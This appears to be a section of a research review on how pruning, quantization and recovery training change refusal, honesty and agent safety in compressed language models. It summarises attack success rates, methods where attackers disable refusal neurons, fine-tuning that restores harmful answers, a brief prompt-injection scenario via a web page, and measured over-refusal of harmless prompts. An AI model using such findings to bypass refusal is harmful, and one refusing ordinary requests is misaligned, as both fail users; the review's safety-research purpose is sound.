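In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems to conflict with the 3% estimate. They studied a 13-billion-weight version of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and ranked 81 of its large components by how strongly each seemed to influence refusal. The unpruned model refused 39% of harmful requests. Refusal fell to 32.5% when they pruned half the weights in the 30 top-ranked components, and to 32.6% when they did the same to 30 random components. When they pruned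 only the top-ranked component, which passes image information to the language model, refusal fell only slightly, to 35.8%.

The two findings are compatible because they concern parts of very different sizes. LLaVA's components contain over 100 million weights each on average, and a critical 3% of weights could be scattered across all of them, in which case no set of 30 components would contain it. Wanda also keeps the most heavily used weights within each component, and the refusal rate of a model that refuses only 39% of harmful requests has little room to fall. The LLaVA result gives reason to doubt that engineers can protect refusal by sparing a few large components, but it provides little evidence about individual weights.

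Producing harmful text also seems to depend on a small set of weights. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) covers models of 8 to 32 billion weights. Removing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-weight model, greatly reduced harmful answers, even to prompts designed to get around refusal. Removing a random set of similar size did not. Weights identified from one type of harm, such as malware, also mattered for others, such as hate speech. The models mostly kept their general abilities, although they followed instructions less well and refused more harmless questions about money.

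The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks, and fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored their ability to answer such requests. Pruning had disrupted their ability to produce harmful text without erasing the knowledge behind it. A model that becomes safer through pruning may therefore become less safe again with further training, though Orgad and colleagues did not test ordinary recovery data. They also stress that the pruned weights are necessary for harmful answers but aren't the whole mechanism.

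Ordinary pruning does not target either set of weights and could remove some of each, which may be one reason its effect on safety varies so much between models. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) proposes pruning as a safety measure, by finding and removing the connections that lead to unsafe output.

Chhabra and Khalili looked for the cause of the damage in the model's internal states rather than its weights. Earlier research had found that refusal depends largely on a single direction, the difference between a model's average internal state on harmful prompts and its average on harmless ones. Compressed models still had such a direction, and adding it to their internal states made them refuse harmless instructions. Quantization left the direction almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity to the original of at least 0.99 (1 means identical). After pruning, the similarity was between 0.34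 and 0.90. Chhabra and Khalili conclude that this shift explains why pruning harms refusal more than quantization does.

The paper's figures weaken that explanation. In both Llama models, pruning guided by refusals shifted the direction further than pruning guided by ordinary instructions, yet it preserved refusal better. Most of the comparisons also pair directions from different layers or different positions in the prompt, which could lower the similarity even without pruning. In the one pruned model where the layer and position both stayed the same, the similarity was 0.90.

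### Refusal after pruning and recovery

The most direct evidence on recovery comes from *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, the study of four small chat models in which function calling returned quickly and mathematics slowly. It tested safety with 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones that look similar, such as how to "kill" a computer program. It counted a reply as a refusal if the first 300 characters contained one of 27 phrases.

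The unpruned models refused 66% to 97% of the harmful prompts. With 2 to 7 layers removed, they refused 29% to 51%. This drop may overstate the danger, because the phrase test counts a garbled reply as compliance and the team did not check whether the replies counted as compliant contained anything harmful.

The damage looks much milder on the study's overall safety score, which averages the share of harmful prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered. The pruned models kept 75% to 85% of their parents' scores on this measure. But a model that never refuses scores 50%, and after correction for this, the pruned models kept only 29% to 64%.

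One of the six pools of recovery data mixed harmful prompts with harmless instructions and used the parent model's answers. The table gives the percentages of harmful and harmless prompts refused, in that order, after four kinds of recovery training. Most of the figures for harmful prompts are calculated from the published overall scores and may be off by about two points.

| | Equal shares, 1 million tokens | Shares by damage, 1 million | Planner's shares, 1 million | Equal shares, 4.48 million |
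| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 89 / 16 | 79 / 15 | 65 / 9 | 83 / 14 |
| Qwen | 99 / 59 | 68 / 9 | 50 / 6 | 98 / 52 |
| SmolLM2 | 75 / 21 | 73 / 19 | 76 / 19 | 67 / 23 |
| OLMo | 79 / 16 | 75 / 12 | 80 / 15 | 83 / 16 |

The effect of safety examples is clearest in Qwen. Its parent refused 97% of harmful prompts but also 51% of harmless ones. When the safety pool received a sixth of the tokens, the recovered model closely matched both rates. When the planner gave the pool no tokens, the recovered model refused only 50% of harmful prompts and 6% of harmless ones. Dividing the tokens according to damage gave the pool roughly 5%, judging by the published scores, and produced rates in between. The shares of other subjects also changed, but the pattern suggests the amount of safety data largely determined how readily Qwen refused.

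Even without safety examples, recovery training restored most of Qwen's ability to treat harmful and harmless prompts differently. The gap between its refusal rates for the two kinds of prompt was 46 points in the parent, about 17 after pruning, 40 after recovery with equal shares and 44 after recovery without the safety pool. Each rate comes from only 100 prompts, so 40 and 44 are too close to distinguish, but the rise from 17 is too large to be noise alone. Training without the safety pool did not restore the parent's readiness to refuse. An engineer might prefer the new balance, since the parent refused so many harmless requests, but it is a poor match for the parent's behaviour.

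The other families don't follow a single pattern. OLMo's rates barely depended on how the team divided the data. The planner lowered both of Llama's rates, but for this model it also trained a different set of weights, so the data may not be the cause. For SmolLM2, the main version of the planner barely changed the rates, while a second version, which gave no credit for scores above the parent's, cut them to 43% and 8%.

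Refusal was easier to restore than mathematics. A million tokens, split into equal shares, restored at least 96% of the overall safety score in every family. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that 50 examples can restore refusal in uncompressed models. However, all the test prompts were short and direct, so a model could refuse them as often as its parent did and still be easier to trick.

Training on the parent's outputs doesn't protect refusal if none of the prompts call for refusal. According to *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), distilling uncompressed models on harmless tasks alone can make them comply with harmful requests more often.

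*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that training on a teacher model's safety responses made three uncompressed models easier to trick. When the data contained only simple refusals, the attack success rate rose by 7 percentage points in one model and fell by 2 and 7 points in the other two.

### Why refusal rates can mislead

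A badly damaged model may fail to help with a harmful request because it can't write a coherent answer to anything. Elluru and colleagues therefore had another language model sort LLaVA's replies to harmful requests into three groups:

| | Genuine refusal | Incoherent reply | Harmful answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unpruned | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| 30% of weights removed | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
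| 50% of weights removed | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |
| 4-bit weights | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% |

If a test counts every reply without harmful content as safe, the model with half its weights removed scores as safer than the original, with 44% safe replies instead of 39%. But its genuine refusals fell by almost half. Recovery training that made this model coherent again could increase harmful answers. On such a test, the training would then appear to have damaged safety when it had only restored the model's ability to write.

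A program that searches for refusal phrases counts incoherent replies as compliance, and it can also miss real refusals. The one in *What Breaks and What Comes Back* at first missed refusals that Llama wrote with a curly apostrophe. After this was fixed, one of the researchers labelled 240 replies without knowing which model had written them. The program agreed with 92% of the labels but still missed about one refusal in eight.

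Some of von Rad and colleagues' safety scores are hard to explain by differences in refusal alone. Their score combines resistance to trick prompts, refusal of misuse and the handling of harmless prompts that look harmful. When they pruned Llama 3.1 8B using Wanda with a 2:4 pattern, its accuracy on MMLU exam questions fell to 28%, close to guessing, yet it kept 96% of the original model's safety score. Zeroing half of Qwen's weights in the 2:4 pattern damaged its general abilities more than zeroing half without a pattern, but left its safety score higher, at 89% compared with 77%. Both results could be due to incoherent or unhelpful replies being scored as safe.

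The two Minitron models kept 84% and 86% of their parent's safety score after pruning and distillation. At least one of them had never had instruction tuning, the stage at which developers usually teach refusal. A model without that training may never have learned to refuse, so its high score is weak evidence that distillation restored refusal.

Across 17 compressed models, von Rad and colleagues found almost no correlation between retained performance and retained safety (−0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1). With so few models, the study could have missed a moderate correlation, and faults in the safety score would have made one even harder to detect. Even so, engineers should test safety separately instead of inferring it from other scores.

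An overly cautious model can also look safe, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect refusal rate on harmful prompts. On that measure alone, Qwen's parent would look almost ideal. Averaging the two refusal tests doesn't solve the problem. Qwen's parent scored 73% overall and the model recovered without safety examples scored about 72%, even though the parent refused nearly twice as many harmful prompts and more than eight times as many harmless ones. A useful report gives both refusal rates and counts incoherent replies separately.

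### Repairing refusal

The simplest repair is to restore some of the pruned weights. Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, did this for six models that take both images and text. They found the attention heads that most influenced replies to harmful requests. Within those heads, they restored the original values of pruned weights that mattered for refusal and were also of some use for ordinary tasks. The method involves no retraining and restored at most about two in every 10,000 pruned weights.

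Li and colleagues removed half the weights with Wanda. The table shows how often each model gave an unsafe reply, averaged over two sets of harmful requests. The last column is the recovery ratio.

| | Unpruned | Pruned | Repaired | Lost safety regained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.9% | 14.5% | 11.0% | 27% |
| Qwen2-VL | 6.8% | 22.2% | 16.8% | 35% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral) | 14.7% | 17.6% | 14.6% | 104% |
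| LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna) | 15.3% | 18.1% | 17.1% | 37% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Llama 3) | 12.9% | 17.7% | 17.0% | 15% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 2.7% | 9.0% | 7.9% | 17% |

The 104% recovery is less impressive than it looks because that model had lost only 2.9 points. In the two Qwen models, which pruning harmed most, the repair regained about a third of the lost safety or less. That is still a lot for so few weights, and it supports the view that a small number of them matter disproportionately. But since most of the loss remained, either the method missed many of the important weights or refusal also depends on something broader. The two tests of ordinary ability used general questions about images and questions about documents, so they do not measure whether the repaired models refuse too many harmless requests.

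Chhabra and Khalili propose an even lighter repair, which slightly strengthens the original refusal direction in one layer of the pruned model. In Llama 2 pruned with ordinary instructions, it reduced the success rate of attacks that add text to the prompt by 41%, from 24% to about 14%. The unpruned model's rate was 9%. Accuracy on five general tests changed by no more than two points. Strengthening a direction that causes refusal could obviously make a model refuse more harmless prompts, but Chhabra and Khalili did not report how often the repaired models did this.

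An engineer could also try to prevent the damage. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that decides what to prune while the model is running and spares the parts important to refusal when a prompt looks harmful. The paper reports refusal rates up to 50% higher than with a similar method that uses the same amount of compute.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, try to make refusal less dependent on a few neurons in the first place. Their method, published in November 2026, has three stages:

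1. It identifies the neurons that contribute most to refusal.
2. It switches them off gradually, starting with the most important, while training the model to prefer safe replies to harmful ones. The model has to learn to refuse using its other neurons.
3. It switches the original neurons back on.

The training set has only 1,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies and 1,000 harmless examples. In the table, the first measure runs from 0 to 1 and shows how much harmful help a model gives after an attacker has disabled the neurons it relies on for refusal. The second is the success rate of ten attacks that only reword the request.

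| | After disabling neurons | Rewording attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 42% → 13% | 2% → 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 48% → 18% | 5% → 1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 53% → 33% | 4% → 4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 69% → 27% | 3% → 1% |

Extra safety training alone doesn't explain the improvement. In Gemma, the same training without switching off any neurons lowered the first measure only to 0.52, and switching off random neurons lowered it to 0.50. Switching off all the important neurons at once lowered it to 0.38, compared with 0.23 for the gradual method. The low rates for harmless prompts are less certain, because the team took its 100 test prompts from the same collection of 250 as its 150 training prompts.

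Dashtbani and Dmitrienko designed this method to resist attackers and did not test it with ordinary compression. If the method does spread refusal more widely through the network, refusal should survive untargeted pruning better, though removing whole layers might still destroy it. They admit they can't directly measure this spread. A useful test would be to apply the method to a parent model, prune both it and an untreated copy, and give both the same recovery training without safety examples.

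### Honesty and long tasks

Refusal is the safety behaviour that researchers have tested most in compressed models, partly because it is easy to count. Honesty is harder to measure, and existing tests don't separate it from knowledge. The truthfulness score that von Rad and colleagues use covers misinformation, invented facts and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). The two Minitron models kept only 71% and 54% of their parent's score, and the one with better mathematics and general knowledge kept less. Across all 17 models, though, truthfulness correlated with general performance, so ability may account for much of the score.

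A model that has lost a fact and a model that defers to a mistaken user can give the same false answer, but only the second failure is one of honesty. *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025) comes closer to this distinction by testing whether different sample texts for pruning make it easier to detect when a pruned model is "lying". Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by 9 to 14 points, but in uncompressed models. None of these studies pressures the parent and the recovered model to answer falsely on questions both can answer, then compares how often each does so. That would test more directly whether recovery training restores honesty.

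An agent, a model that carries out tasks by calling other programs, can also do harm through an action it takes during a long task, such as opening a private file or entering a password. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) points out that most safety training supervises the final reply instead of these intermediate actions. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* studies models intended as agents, but it tests refusal and function calling separately, one prompt at a time. A recovered model could pass both tests and still make a harmful call when the request comes from a web page it reads during a task.

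Small losses in safety behaviour build up over long tasks. If a recovered model took a harmful action at 1% of the steps where one was possible, a test of 100 single prompts could easily miss it. Over a task with 50 such steps, each independent of the others, the model would take at least one harmful action about 40% of the time.
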